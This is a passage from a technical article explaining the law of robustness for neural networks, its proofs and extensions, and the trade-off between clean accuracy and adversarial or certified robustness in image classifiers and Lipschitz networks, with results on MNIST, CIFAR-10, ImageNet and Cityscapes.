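With d = 50, c = 1 and L = 1, the probability of fitting one difficult label is at most about 3 in 100 billion. Raising L to 3 raises the bound to 0.12, which is over a billion times higher. If MNIST's 60,000 images have random labels and 30,000 of those labels are difficult, a function with L = 1 fits all 60,000 with probability at most e^(−729,000).

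Training can choose among many functions after seeing the labels. The probability that at least one of N functions fits is at most N times the probability for one, or

exp(log N − nd/L²).

This is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L². A network with p real parameters represents infinitely many functions, but nearly equal parameters give nearly the same function, so it is enough to count the points of a fine grid. If each parameter can take m values on the grid, N is m^p and log N is p · log m. Bounding the weights keeps m from becoming enormous. A fit requires p · log m to be at least about nd/L², and rearranging gives the law.

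The proof for an approximate fit needs one more step. Each label is its expected value plus noise z_i. Bubeck and Sellke show that a predictor can fit below the noise level only if the average of f(x_i) · z_i over the sample is at least about ε/4. But a smooth f is almost constant over the data, so this average is almost zero because the random noise averages out. The same counting argument then completes the proof.

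### A lookup table that reaches the bound

A simple construction fits the data smoothly with close to the number of parameters the law requires. In high dimensions, randomly chosen inputs are almost always at least 1 apart, as long as n grows only polynomially with d. We can therefore put a cone-shaped bump of radius ½ around each training input, with height y_i at the centre and zero at the edge. The bumps don't overlap, so their sum equals every label exactly, and its slope is never more than 2. Each bump needs d numbers for its centre and one for its height, so the whole function has n(d + 1) parameters.

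The same construction works for smaller models if the inputs are first projected onto fewer dimensions. Using a quarter of the dimensions takes about a quarter of the parameters but halves the distances between inputs, so the bumps must be twice as steep. The required steepness follows √(nd/p) until only about log n dimensions are left.

The construction is a lookup table that returns the memorised label near each training input and zero almost everywhere else, so it is useless as a classifier. But it has a small Lipschitz constant and fits the sample perfectly, and the law concerns only these two properties.

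### From the formula to real datasets

The estimate of 3 million parameters for MNIST assumes that all the constants are about 1, and the proven bound is much lower. A network with p parameters, each a 16-bit number, can represent at most 65,536^p functions, or about e^(11.1p). An exact fit with L = 1 requires 11.1p to be at least 729,000, so the network needs at least about 66,000 parameters. The general theorem has weaker constants because it also covers approximate fits. In Bubeck and Sellke's version for a finite list of functions, the exponent nd/L² becomes ε²nd/(10⁴cL²), which is at most 300 for these numbers.

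The factor ε/σ also matters. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets have wrong labels or other inaccuracies. Flipping 3.3% of ±1 labels gives a σ² of about 0.13. Even an exact fit then requires only 0.13 × nd parameters for a constant of 1, or about 400,000 instead of 3 million.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments by Mądry and colleagues, who trained networks of different sizes on adversarial examples of MNIST digits. Accuracy under attack jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Under the law, the number of parameters required is about nd, which is between 1 and 10 million for effective dimensions between 15 and 150. Bubeck and Sellke concluded that this estimate is far from perfect but much closer than the classical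 rule of one parameter per example, which would give tens of thousands.

They call the comparison highly speculative and list several mismatches. The experiments limited attack size in the ℓ∞ norm, while the theorem uses ℓ2. Mądry and colleagues measured accuracy under attack on test images, but the law relates training error to the Lipschitz constant. The effective dimension is also uncertain by a factor of ten, so many other rules would fit a single dataset about as well.

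For ImageNet, they took 14 million images with about 200,000 values each and assumed an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude lower than the number of values, which gives 10 to 100 billion parameters. They raised the possibility that robust ImageNet models did not yet exist simply because networks were too small, since the networks people were training for robustness on ImageNet had between 100 million and 1 billion parameters.

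This estimate depends heavily on its inputs. The standard 1,000-class training set has about 1.3 million images rather than 14 million, which lowers the range to roughly 1 to 10 billion parameters. LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, is within that range but certifies only 22.4% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1. Bubeck and Sellke also cite a published estimate that ImageNet has an effective dimension of only about 40. With 14 million images, nd would then be about 560 million, no more than the number of parameters in networks of the time.

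The scale of L makes an even larger difference. The law requires nd parameters for a Lipschitz constant of about 1 on inputs of length 1, but certified networks are guaranteed to be far less smooth than that. If two typical ImageNet pictures differ by 0.25 in each of their 150,528 values, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, they are about 97 apart. To certify a radius of 1, a score between −1 and 1 needs a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in these units. Rescaling the pictures so that they are about 1 apart raises that constant to 97. The law then requires nd/97² parameters, which is 1 to 10 million instead of 10 to 100 billion.

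This calculation is also rough. Bubeck and Sellke point out that data confined to a smaller region behave as though they had more dimensions, which would raise the figure. But the gap is four orders of magnitude, so the law gives little reason to think that too few parameters limit ImageNet models at the radii researchers currently certify. The law also restricts only models that fit noise. LipNeXt has a Lipschitz constant of 1 by design at any size, so its existence neither confirms nor contradicts the law.

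### The original conjecture for two layers

The law began as a conjecture about networks with one hidden layer, in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layers Neural Networks*. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2021) conjectured that, for most datasets, any such network with k hidden neurons that fits n labels perfectly has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(n/k). Since k neurons on d-dimensional inputs have about kd parameters, this is the same rate as √(nd/p). If the conjecture holds, fitting the labels smoothly takes about one neuron per example, whereas fitting alone takes only one neuron for every d examples. They proved special cases, such as n about as large as d, and a weaker version that replaces the Lipschitz constant with an upper bound computed from the weights.

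The conjecture places no limit on the size of the weights, so Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, which requires one, did not settle it. Their three-layer counterexample made the limit look essential, but the two-layer case remained open until July 2026. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) then proved the conjecture, up to one logarithmic factor, for ReLU and every other continuous piecewise linear activation. The proof covers random inputs from a sphere in at least three dimensions or from a Gaussian distribution.

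When weights can be arbitrarily large, no finite grid of parameters covers every network, so Shmalo counts functions instead. Each ReLU neuron is flat on one side of a hyperplane and sloped on the other, which puts a crease in the network's output. Neurons that share a hyperplane can be merged into one. Each crease then contains points that lie on no other crease, where the slope changes by exactly that neuron's coefficient. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L can change by at most 2L, so no coefficient can exceed 2L.

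Large weights that seem to cancel therefore always leave a trace. Take

1000 · ReLU(x) − 1000 · ReLU(x − 0.001).

This function never rises above 1, but its slope is 1000 between 0 and 0.001. Conversely, any network with a small Lipschitz constant has an equivalent form with small coefficients, and one can cover those forms with a finite grid and count them as before.

The argument fails for smooth activations such as tanh, which have no creases. The difference between two nearly identical tanh neurons, divided by the shift between them, has a moderate slope however large the weights become. The conjecture is still open for general activations at most widths and dimensions, and nobody has yet removed the logarithm for ReLU networks.

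### Data that are less concentrated

Real images may not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu and colleagues dropped this assumption and required only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. Their lower bound is ε · √(n/p), without the factor d. They suggest that about n parameters may therefore be enough for a smooth fit, and they cite robust models with about a million parameters for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10.

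This inference does not follow, because a weaker lower bound that holds for all data does not show that fewer parameters are enough on any particular data. Isoperimetric inputs still require the larger number, nd. The bound also adds little. Peter (2026) notes in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* that fitting below the noise level, smoothly or not, takes at least about nε² parameters. With that many parameters, the bound ε · √(n/p) is never much more than 1. Wu and colleagues also present their bound as confirming the two-layer conjecture for bounded weights, but the conjecture is stated in terms of neurons rather than parameters. For k neurons, their bound gives √(n/(kd)), which is smaller than the conjectured rate by a factor of √d.

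Their other result holds for models of any size. Every function that fits n noisily labeled points in d dimensions to below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order ε · n^(1/d), because a ball can hold only a limited number of well-separated points. More data therefore makes smooth fitting harder, but the effect is negligible unless n is exponentially large in d. For MNIST with 50 dimensions, n^(1/d) is 1.25. In ten dimensions, it would take ten billion examples for n^(1/d) to reach 10.

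Peter studied log-concave distributions, a case between isoperimetry and arbitrary data. They include the bell curve, but also the Laplace distribution, whose heavier tails put more points far from the center. There, a smooth function has enough distance to reach an unusual value, so noise is easier to fit. In November 2026, Peter proved that the law holds at full strength for log-concave inputs, up to a factor of at most √(log d), provided that the model has at most about 16 parameters per example, or fewer when the weights can be large.

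Beyond that limit, the guaranteed lower bound on the Lipschitz constant falls faster as the model grows, and a constant of order 1 requires only about n√d parameters. For the MNIST numbers, this is 420,000 instead of 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke had already noted this weaker form. Peter added an example with Laplace inputs in which the bound does weaken, although its predictors are an artificial list of functions rather than a neural network. So the claim that a smooth predictor needs d times as many parameters, or about nd in total, depends on the data having tails as light as those of a bell curve, and nobody has shown this for photographs.

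### Cross-entropy and several classes

The original proof uses squared error, not cross-entropy. Bubeck and Sellke sketched an extension to other losses for predictors with a single output. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness*, extended the law to predictors with several outputs and to every Bregman divergence, a family of losses that includes squared error and cross-entropy. For all these losses, the best prediction is the average label given the input. Their proof can therefore split the training loss into a nonnegative part that measures distance from the best prediction and parts that average to zero unless the predictor has fitted the noise.

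For cross-entropy, the general bound requires every class to have at least some fixed probability at every input, so a clear photograph of a boat would sometimes have to be labelled "dog". Mislabelled data might approximately satisfy this, but carefully checked data would not. The bound also shrinks by a factor of K, the number of classes, so the number of parameters it requires shrinks by a factor of K², or 100 for ten classes. Das and colleagues derive a stronger bound specifically for cross-entropy.

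### Class stability

A classifier's label jumps at the decision boundary, so the law can apply only to its scores, and rescaling the scores changes their Lipschitz constant without changing the labels. Von Berg and colleagues replaced the Lipschitz constant with class stability, S, which depends only on the labels. S is the classifier's average distance to the decision boundary over all inputs. Because S is an average, unlike a Lipschitz constant, one steep spot in the input space has little effect on it.

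Their theorem concerns a finite list of classifiers, with the logarithm of its length playing the role of p. Suppose that even the best classifier on the list has an error rate of at least ε on new data. With high probability, any classifier whose training error is lower than this best rate by ε has a class stability of at most order

(1/ε) · √(p/(nd)),

or of order 1/√d if that is larger. With about n parameters, a classifier that overfits in this way must therefore lie close to its own boundary on average. A class stability of order 1 requires about nd parameters, as in the original law. The theorem covers networks with low-precision weights and networks whose units switch abruptly between 0 and 1, neither of which needs to have a Lipschitz score.

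Going from a finite list to all real parameter values is again difficult. For example, if the label is the sign of the score w · tanh(x), changing w from 0.001 to −0.001 hardly changes the score but reverses every label, so a grid of parameter values no longer covers all the classifiers. Von Berg and colleagues solve this by requiring that the scores be Lipschitz and stay away from zero on average. They then bound the average of |g(x)|/L, where g is the score and L its Lipschitz constant. For a two-class network this ratio is the certified radius, so the theorem limits the average certified radius of a network that fits noise.

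The uniform distribution on a high-dimensional sphere is a single isoperimetric distribution. If a classifier divides this sphere into equal halves, almost every point lies close to the boundary, no matter how many parameters the classifier has. To fit mixed labels and still have a class stability of order 1, a classifier must give nearly the whole sphere one label and use the other only in small regions around that class's training inputs, as a lookup table does. The theorem is more relevant to mixtures, where each class can occupy its own region, and von Berg and colleagues state that their framework extends to them.

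They also measured class stability in trained networks. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 units each, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. All reached at least 99% training accuracy except one small network, which they left out. To estimate an image's distance to the boundary, they increased the size of an attack until the prediction changed.

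Wider networks were more stable, and stability rose along with test accuracy before levelling off. The size of the weights, a traditional measure of complexity, did not follow test accuracy. The average ratio of the margin to an estimated Lipschitz constant also grew with width. On MNIST, the pattern held even for networks whose units switch between 0 and 1, which suggests that the second theorem assumes the Lipschitz condition only to make the proof easier.

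These results follow the direction the theory predicts but are a weak test of it. The theorem gives an upper limit on stability, and a rising curve below that limit could have other causes. An attack can also miss the nearest boundary point, so the measured distances may be too large. On CIFAR-10, the fully connected networks reached only about 50% test accuracy.

### Fitting noise and resisting attacks

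The law applies only to models that fit noise, and a designer may not want such a model. Bubeck and Sellke restate their result as a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's average loss on training data and on new data. For predictors with Lipschitz constant L and p parameters, this gap is at most of order L · √(p/(nd)), plus terms that shrink as n grows. If p is a hundredth of nd and L is 1, the main term is about 0.1. A smooth model that is too small to memorise noise therefore has a training loss close to its loss on new data.

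Bubeck and Sellke mention that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level avoids the law. Rice, Wong and Kolter had tested early stopping for adversarial training in 2020 and found that it helped.

Whether a model that fits its training data smoothly also resists attacks on new data is a separate question, and Bubeck and Sellke called the link between the two a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took up this problem in February 2026. They let an attacker move each input by up to ρ and compare the worst-case squared error on training data with that on new data. If a predictor fits below the noise level, the second exceeds the first by at least

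ε − 2Lρ · √(σ² − ε) − L²ρ².

Moving an input by ρ changes the prediction by at most Lρ, so a low training error stays fairly low under attack. On new data, the error is at least σ² even without an attack. Suppose σ² is 0.25, the training error is 0.09 and Lρ is 0.1. The training error under attack is then at most (0.3 + 0.1)², or 0.16, while the error on new data is at least 0.25, so the two differ by at least 0.09.

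The guaranteed difference is largest when L is small. A smooth predictor that has memorised noise looks robust on its training data but does worse on new data, so robustness measured on the training set can be misleading. More and colleagues leave experiments to later work, and their bounds do not involve the number of parameters, so their result does not support the idea that adding parameters improves accuracy under attack.

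Experiments partly support that idea. Bubeck and Sellke cite several in which larger networks were much more robust after adversarial training, and size helped robustness more than it usually helps clean accuracy. But the law makes size only necessary for a smooth fit to noise, not sufficient. Peter describes work by Bombari and colleagues on two simplified kinds of network. The first, in which only the last layer is trained on top of random features, stayed sensitive to small input changes however many parameters it had. The second, an idealised model of a very wide network, became robust once it had about nd parameters, but only with suitable activations.

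## Whether smoothness costs accuracy

Networks trained to resist attacks usually make more mistakes on ordinary images. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Chiron and colleagues, a standard ResNet-18 classified 93% of clean test images correctly. Adversarial training lowered this to 87%, and a version built to have a Lipschitz constant of 4 reached only 78%. Some researchers have argued that such losses are unavoidable because accuracy and robustness conflict in the data themselves. Others blame the training methods or the small number of training images.

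### A problem where the two goals conflict

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used a simple model to argue that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One reliable feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

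Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. Each weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the reliable feature.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06, or 2η, hardly affects the reliable feature, which is always +1 or −1. But the attacker can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, or the reverse, and their average then has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses only the average falls from 99.87% accuracy to 0.13%, while one that uses only the reliable feature stays at 95%.

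Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier escapes this conflict. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

δ · p/(1 − p),

or 19δ for p = 0.95. A clean accuracy of 99% therefore allows at most 19% robust accuracy, and 96% allows at most 76%.

The reason lies in inputs whose reliable feature disagrees with the average of the weak ones. Without an attacker, nearly all of these come from the 5% of cases where the reliable feature is wrong, but under attack they come mostly from the 95% where it is right. The classifier cannot distinguish the two kinds. If it may err on only 1% of clean inputs, it can follow the reliable feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts, since a fifth of 5% is 1%. It then withstands at most a fifth of the attacks on the other 95%, or 19% of all inputs.

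More data would not help, because the bound holds even for a learner that knows the distribution exactly. However, the bound depends on the constant-in-the-ball definition, which keeps the original label after the attack. With the numbers above, when the two kinds of feature disagree on a natural input, the weak ones are right about 39 times in 40. The definition therefore counts the best available answer to the altered input as an error. That seems fair if the attack leaves the object in a photograph unchanged, but less fair if the changed features are evidence of a different object.

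Tsipras and colleagues also trained image networks on samples of different sizes. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few images, especially on handwritten digits, but lowered it when the networks used the full training sets. Their model can explain this pattern, since a learner with too little data to find the weak features loses no accuracy by giving them up. But the same pattern would appear if robust features existed and took far more data to learn.

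### Splitting the robust error

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error of any classifier into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share it gets right but that an attacker can push across the nearby decision boundary. Adding Lange and Vasilyan's boundary volume to the natural error gave only an upper bound on robust risk, because the volume also counts inputs near the boundary that the classifier already gets wrong. The boundary error leaves those inputs out, so the natural and boundary errors add up to exactly the robust risk.

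Zhang and colleagues gave an example where reducing natural error increases boundary error. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, in stripes of width ε that alternate between the two labels. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but every input is within ε of the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time but has no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%. The trade-off arises because the stripes touch. The equation does not imply a trade-off, and both errors can be zero if the classes are far enough apart.

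They turned the equation into a training method called TRADES. In the notation of UCSD ML, a blog by machine-learning researchers at the University of California, San Diego, it minimises the average of

loss(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ in the ball of loss(f(x), f(x′)).

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises changes in the output within the ball and doesn't use the true label, so it measures only stability. Standard adversarial training instead compares the output at x′ with the label y. In TRADES, the designer sets the balance between the two terms with β.

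Raising β does not always lower clean accuracy. In CIFAR-10 tests with a radius of 0.031, or about 8/255, increasing β from 1 to 3 raised clean accuracy from 85.0% to 85.6% and accuracy under a ten-step attack from 43.7% to 46.6%. Increasing β further to 6 raised accuracy under attack to 48.6% but lowered clean accuracy to 84.5%.

### How far apart the classes are

Those tests come from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), in which Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argued that the trade-off is not inherent in image data. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between the closest images with different labels in four datasets. If two such images are more than twice the attack radius apart, their perturbation balls do not overlap, and a classifier can label every point in both balls correctly. Pixel values in the table run from 0 to 1, and the last column gives half the smallest distance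 between differently labeled training images.

| Dataset | Usual radius | Closest training pair | Closest test and training image | Largest radius without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

In every dataset the usual radius is well below the limit. Yang and colleagues had to remove a few images to get these figures, including duplicates with conflicting labels. In SVHN they removed three out of 73,257.

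When classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust. One such classifier scores each class by the distance from x to the nearest possible member of that class, divided by r, and picks the class with the lowest score. A picture of a cat has a cat score of 0, and all its other scores are at least 2. Moving the picture by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so the cat score stays below 1, the others stay above 1, and the classifier still picks cat.

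Each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. This bound is global because the distance to a set has a Lipschitz constant of 1 everywhere, though Yang and colleagues present it as a local property. Even a global Lipschitz constraint therefore allows perfect accuracy if the classes are separated.

The measured distances are weaker evidence that real classes are separated. In the ℓ∞ norm, two pictures are far apart if even one pixel differs a lot. A finite sample from the model of Tsipras and colleagues would also look separated by this measure, even though no classifier for that model is both highly accurate and robust. With 10,000 weak features and 50,000 samples, the closest two samples from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, over thirty times the 0.12 needed to keep balls of radius 0.06 apart.

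Yang and colleagues reply that Tsipras and colleagues' theorem applies only when the attack radius is at least 2η, while real attacks are much smaller than the measured separation. But 2η is the difference between the class averages in each weak feature, which can be tiny even when all the samples are far apart, so the comparison doesn't rule out a similar conflict between accuracy and robustness in photographs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only samples, and that a conclusion about all possible images requires assuming the samples are representative.

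Human vision is better evidence that good robust classifiers exist, because people label these pictures accurately and changes of a few brightness steps do not confuse them. But Tsipras and colleagues note that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use features that people ignore. Human performance therefore doesn't establish that a robust classifier could match the best clean accuracy.

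### A robust classifier that no sample reveals

Yang and colleagues' classifier depends on the distance from an input to every possible photograph of a cat. With a finite training set, we can measure distances only to the training images, and classifying an input by the nearest one is the nearest-neighbour rule. This rule gives the same answers as their classifier only in the limit of infinite data.

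Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, showed that a robust classifier can exist and still be very hard to learn. In their example, inputs have many large features, each +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. The label is a fixed but arbitrary function φ of the large features, and the sign of the tiny feature always equals the label.

For a training set of 50,000 examples, the construction uses 22 large features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. A classifier that uses the sign of the tiny feature is always right on clean inputs, but an attacker can erase that feature with an almost invisible change. A perfect robust classifier also exists, which rounds each large feature to +1 or −1 and looks up φ. No perturbation shorter than 1 affects it.

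The learner, however, has seen φ for at most 1.2% of the combinations. Since φ is arbitrary, those labels give no information about the rest, and without the tiny feature the learner can only guess. Averaged over all possible φ, its robust accuracy is at most about 50.6%. Even unlimited computation would not help, because the sample doesn't contain the needed information, whereas in the cryptographic example the only obstacle was computation.

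Prach and Lampert prove that if the inputs are bounded and a robust classifier exists at ℓ∞ radius δ, the nearest-neighbour rule reaches 99% robust accuracy at radius δ/2 with 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d examples. Here d is the number of input values and the brackets mean rounding up, so the number of examples grows exponentially with d. For δ = 0.106 and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it is 37 × 10^3072. Real images vary in far fewer ways, and Prach and Lampert estimate an effective dimension of about 28. Even so, about 10^31 images would be needed to bring the typical nearest neighbour within an ℓ2 distance of about 1.

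Photographs are not arbitrary functions of their large features, so this theorem shows only what can go wrong. To test whether anything similar occurs in CIFAR-10, Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them, and trained networks on images rebuilt from only some of these directions. The table gives test results in percent, with certified robust accuracy at a radius of 36/255.

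| Components kept | Share of variance | Clean accuracy, ordinary network | Certified robust accuracy, 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 31 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 61 |
| 513–3,072 | 2 | 85 | 9 |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74 | 86 | 35 |
| All | 100 | 94 | 62 |

An ordinary network reached 85% accuracy using directions that carry only 2% of the variance. An attacker can easily overwrite a signal that small, and the 1-Lipschitz network could hardly use it. CIFAR-10 contains these small but useful features, as do both theoretical models.

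In the table, removing the last 2,560 components lowered ordinary clean accuracy by only three percentage points, because most of the information in them is also available in the first 512. If robustness required giving up only those 2,560 components, a robust network could still reach about 91% clean accuracy. This is only a rough guide, because the first 512 components may also contain fragile features.

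### Temperature and the choice of a boundary

Lipschitz networks can have decision boundaries as complicated as those of ordinary networks, as Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Pay attention to your loss*. The common explanation for the lower accuracy of Lipschitz networks, that the constraint prevents complicated boundaries, is therefore wrong. Dividing all the scores of an ordinary network by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same predictions, and so the same accuracy and true robustness. Béthune and colleagues also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, a task that requires a very irregular boundary.

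The Lipschitz constraint affects accuracy through the training loss. An ordinary network can bring its cross-entropy loss close to zero by making its scores larger. A 1-Lipschitz network can raise its scores at one image only by moving the boundary farther from that image, which may put other images on the wrong side. The choice of loss function determines whether moving the boundary this way lowers the total loss.

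Suppose four groups of pictures lie on a line. Dogs at 0 make up 40% of the data, cats at 1 make up 10%, dogs at 2 make up 10%, and cats at 3 make up 40%. A score f predicts "cat" when it is positive, and its slope can be at most 1. With y = 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, the cross-entropy loss at temperature t is the average of log(1 + exp(−y · f(x)/t)).

At t = 1, the function with the lowest loss is f(x) = x − 1.5. It certifies the two large groups at a radius of 1.5 but misclassifies both small ones, for an accuracy of 80%. At t = 0.1, the lowest-loss function has scores of about −0.57, 0.43, −0.43 and 0.57 at the four points, and it classifies every picture correctly. The errors disappear when t falls below about 0.51.

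Which function is better depends on the radius. The low-temperature function has 100% certified robust accuracy up to a radius of 0.43 but 0% at a radius of 1, while the other has 80% in both cases. Neighbouring groups are 1 apart, so an error-free classifier can be robust everywhere up to a radius of 0.5. Beyond that, accuracy and robustness conflict, even though the classes are separated.

Béthune and colleagues characterised two extremes for two-class problems. One is the signed distance to the best possible boundary, which gives the largest certificates among the most accurate classifiers. The other is the function with the largest average certificate, counting the radius as negative when the answer is wrong. As the temperature rises, minimising cross-entropy approaches this second function, which can be a poor classifier even when the classes do not overlap.

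Their notation inverts the one used here: they multiply the scores by τ = 1/t. Common software sets τ to 1, and they partly blame this default for the poor reputation of Lipschitz networks. After adjusting the loss, they reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small 1-Lipschitz network.

Prach and Lampert confirmed that the loss matters, using a single network design. One setting of the loss gave 93.2% clean accuracy and no certified robust accuracy, while another gave 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% certified robust accuracy. The first setting divides the scores by their spread, so larger scores don't reduce the loss and training doesn't push the network to widen its margins. Prach and Lampert found no setting that did well on both measures.

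Chiron and colleagues moved along the same curve by changing L, because raising L has the same effect on the loss as lowering the temperature. Their CIFAR-10 results are below, in percent.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy, radius 36/255 | Accuracy under AutoAttack, ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1 | 55.9 | 47.5 |
| L = 4 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 51.8 |
| L = 16 | 85.5 | 47.2 | 46.1 |
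| L = 32 | 86.7 | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| L = 128 | 88.6 | 0.8 | 32.8 |
| Adversarial training, L unconstrained | 87.0 | none | 61.9 |

The network with L = 1 is worse than the one with L = 4 on every measure, so its low clean accuracy brings no gain in robustness. From L = 4 upwards, clean accuracy does trade off against robustness, but certified accuracy overstates the trade-off. Between L = 4 and L = 128, certified robust accuracy falls almost to zero, while accuracy under a much larger attack falls by only 19 points. The adversarially trained network has about the same clean accuracy as the L = 32 network but is 20 points more accurate under attack. The attack may have missed some adversarial examples, but a gap this large suggests that these Lipschitz networks are well short of the best possible combination of clean accuracy and robustness.

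Chiron and colleagues propose LiST, a method that chooses L automatically. After each pass through the training data, LiST finds the temperature that best matches the network's confidence to its accuracy on held-out images, then divides L by that temperature. An overconfident network therefore gets a tighter limit. On CIFAR-10, L settled near 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10, and the resulting network had 86.6% clean accuracy and 34.5% certified robust accuracy. Adding an offset of 3 to the loss to reward wider margins lowered clean accuracy to 76.9% and raised certified robust accuracy to 63.1%. Matching confidence to accuracy is a convenient way to choose a balance between clean and robust accuracy, but it doesn't remove the trade-off.

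Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, found the same behaviour in networks that label every pixel of an image. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, a Lipschitz network tuned for accuracy labelled 92.1% of pixels correctly, against 94.4% for the unconstrained design, but its predictions were too fragile to certify at any useful radius. With a higher temperature, they certified 81.8% of pixels at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1. A change of that length, spread evenly over a 1,024 × 1,024 image, alters each colour value by about one-seventieth of a brightness step.

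Pixel accuracy also misses much of the drop in performance, because roads and buildings fill most of each picture. For each class, a stricter measure divides the area where prediction and truth agree by the total area that either assigns to that class, then averages the results across classes. The accuracy-tuned Lipschitz network scored 51.8 on this measure, and the unconstrained network scored 64.6. For the class covering people in the street, the guaranteed score fell from 47.4 without an attack to 3.8 at a radius of 0.1. A real attack might do less damage than this worst-case bound allows.

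### What more data buys

A Lipschitz network can learn boundaries that fit the training data, but they may generalise poorly. In experiments by Prach and Lampert, a fully connected 1-Lipschitz network reached almost perfect certified robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images at a radius of 1, about seven times the usual 36/255, but did much worse on test images. This contradicts their earlier view, in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023), that fitting the training data generally seemed harder than generalising from it.

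Yang and colleagues had found a similar gap with adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 network withstood a ten-step attack on about 93% of training images but only 44% of test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, raised the test accuracy of TRADES under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% with β = 6, and raised clean accuracy slightly. On SVHN with β = 3, accuracy under attack rose from 54.4% to 62.4% and clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.0%. Because both accuracies improved, the original networks had not reached any unavoidable limit.

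There was already theoretical evidence that robust learning needs more examples. As Prach and Lampert recount, Schmidt and colleagues studied two classes with Gaussian distributions in 2018. One labelled example is enough to learn an accurate classifier for them, but learning a robust one takes on the order of ε²√d/log d examples for an ℓ∞ radius of ε. This grows far more slowly than the exponential requirement in Prach and Lampert's construction. The number of examples needed for real data could be anywhere between the two.

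In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune and colleagues proved that a 1-Lipschitz network's training loss approaches its loss on new data as the training set grows, regardless of the network's size. But they gave no rate for this convergence, so we can't tell from the theorem whether 50,000 images are close to enough.

Prach and Lampert measured the effect of the amount of training data by training on subsets of CIFAR-10. They ran proportionally more passes on the smaller subsets so that every network received the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the data raised certified robust accuracy at 36/255 by about five percentage points. Extra computation on a fixed set of images helped much less, and the gains levelled off.

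If this trend continued from 62% at 50,000 images, reaching 92% would take six more doublings, or 3.2 million images. The trend must flatten before 100%, as it did on MNIST, so the real number would be higher. CIFAR-10 has no more training images, so researchers use diffusion models to generate similar ones. Prach and Lampert found that generated images extended the trend, but the gains for their own 1-Lipschitz networks eventually faded when they did not also enlarge the network.

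Hu and colleagues trained the best Lipschitz network at the time, which reached 78.1% with the help of a million generated images. They filtered those images with a model trained on 940 million other images, so some of the gain may come from information outside CIFAR-10. LipNeXt has since reached 81.7%, also with generated images.

Adding generated images to the training data also raised LipNeXt's clean accuracy, from 85.0% to 92.7%. The network trained with these images was twice as large, but size alone probably explains little of the gain, since quadrupling the network's size had earlier added only 3.5 points.

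In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues studied how robustness to ℓ∞ attacks grows with scale. According to Prach and Lampert, they concluded that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 with the techniques of the time would take far more computation than training a recent large language model. This forecast doesn't establish a limit for classifiers built with other techniques. The most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison still fails on about a quarter of attacked images.

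### How much of the loss is forced

On ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 1, the best smoothed classifier leads the largest LipNeXt by about 40 percentage points in both clean and certified robust accuracy, far more than sampling error could explain. Because a better classifier exists, most of the accuracy LipNeXt loses at this radius is avoidable and comes from how researchers build and train Lipschitz networks rather than from the photographs.

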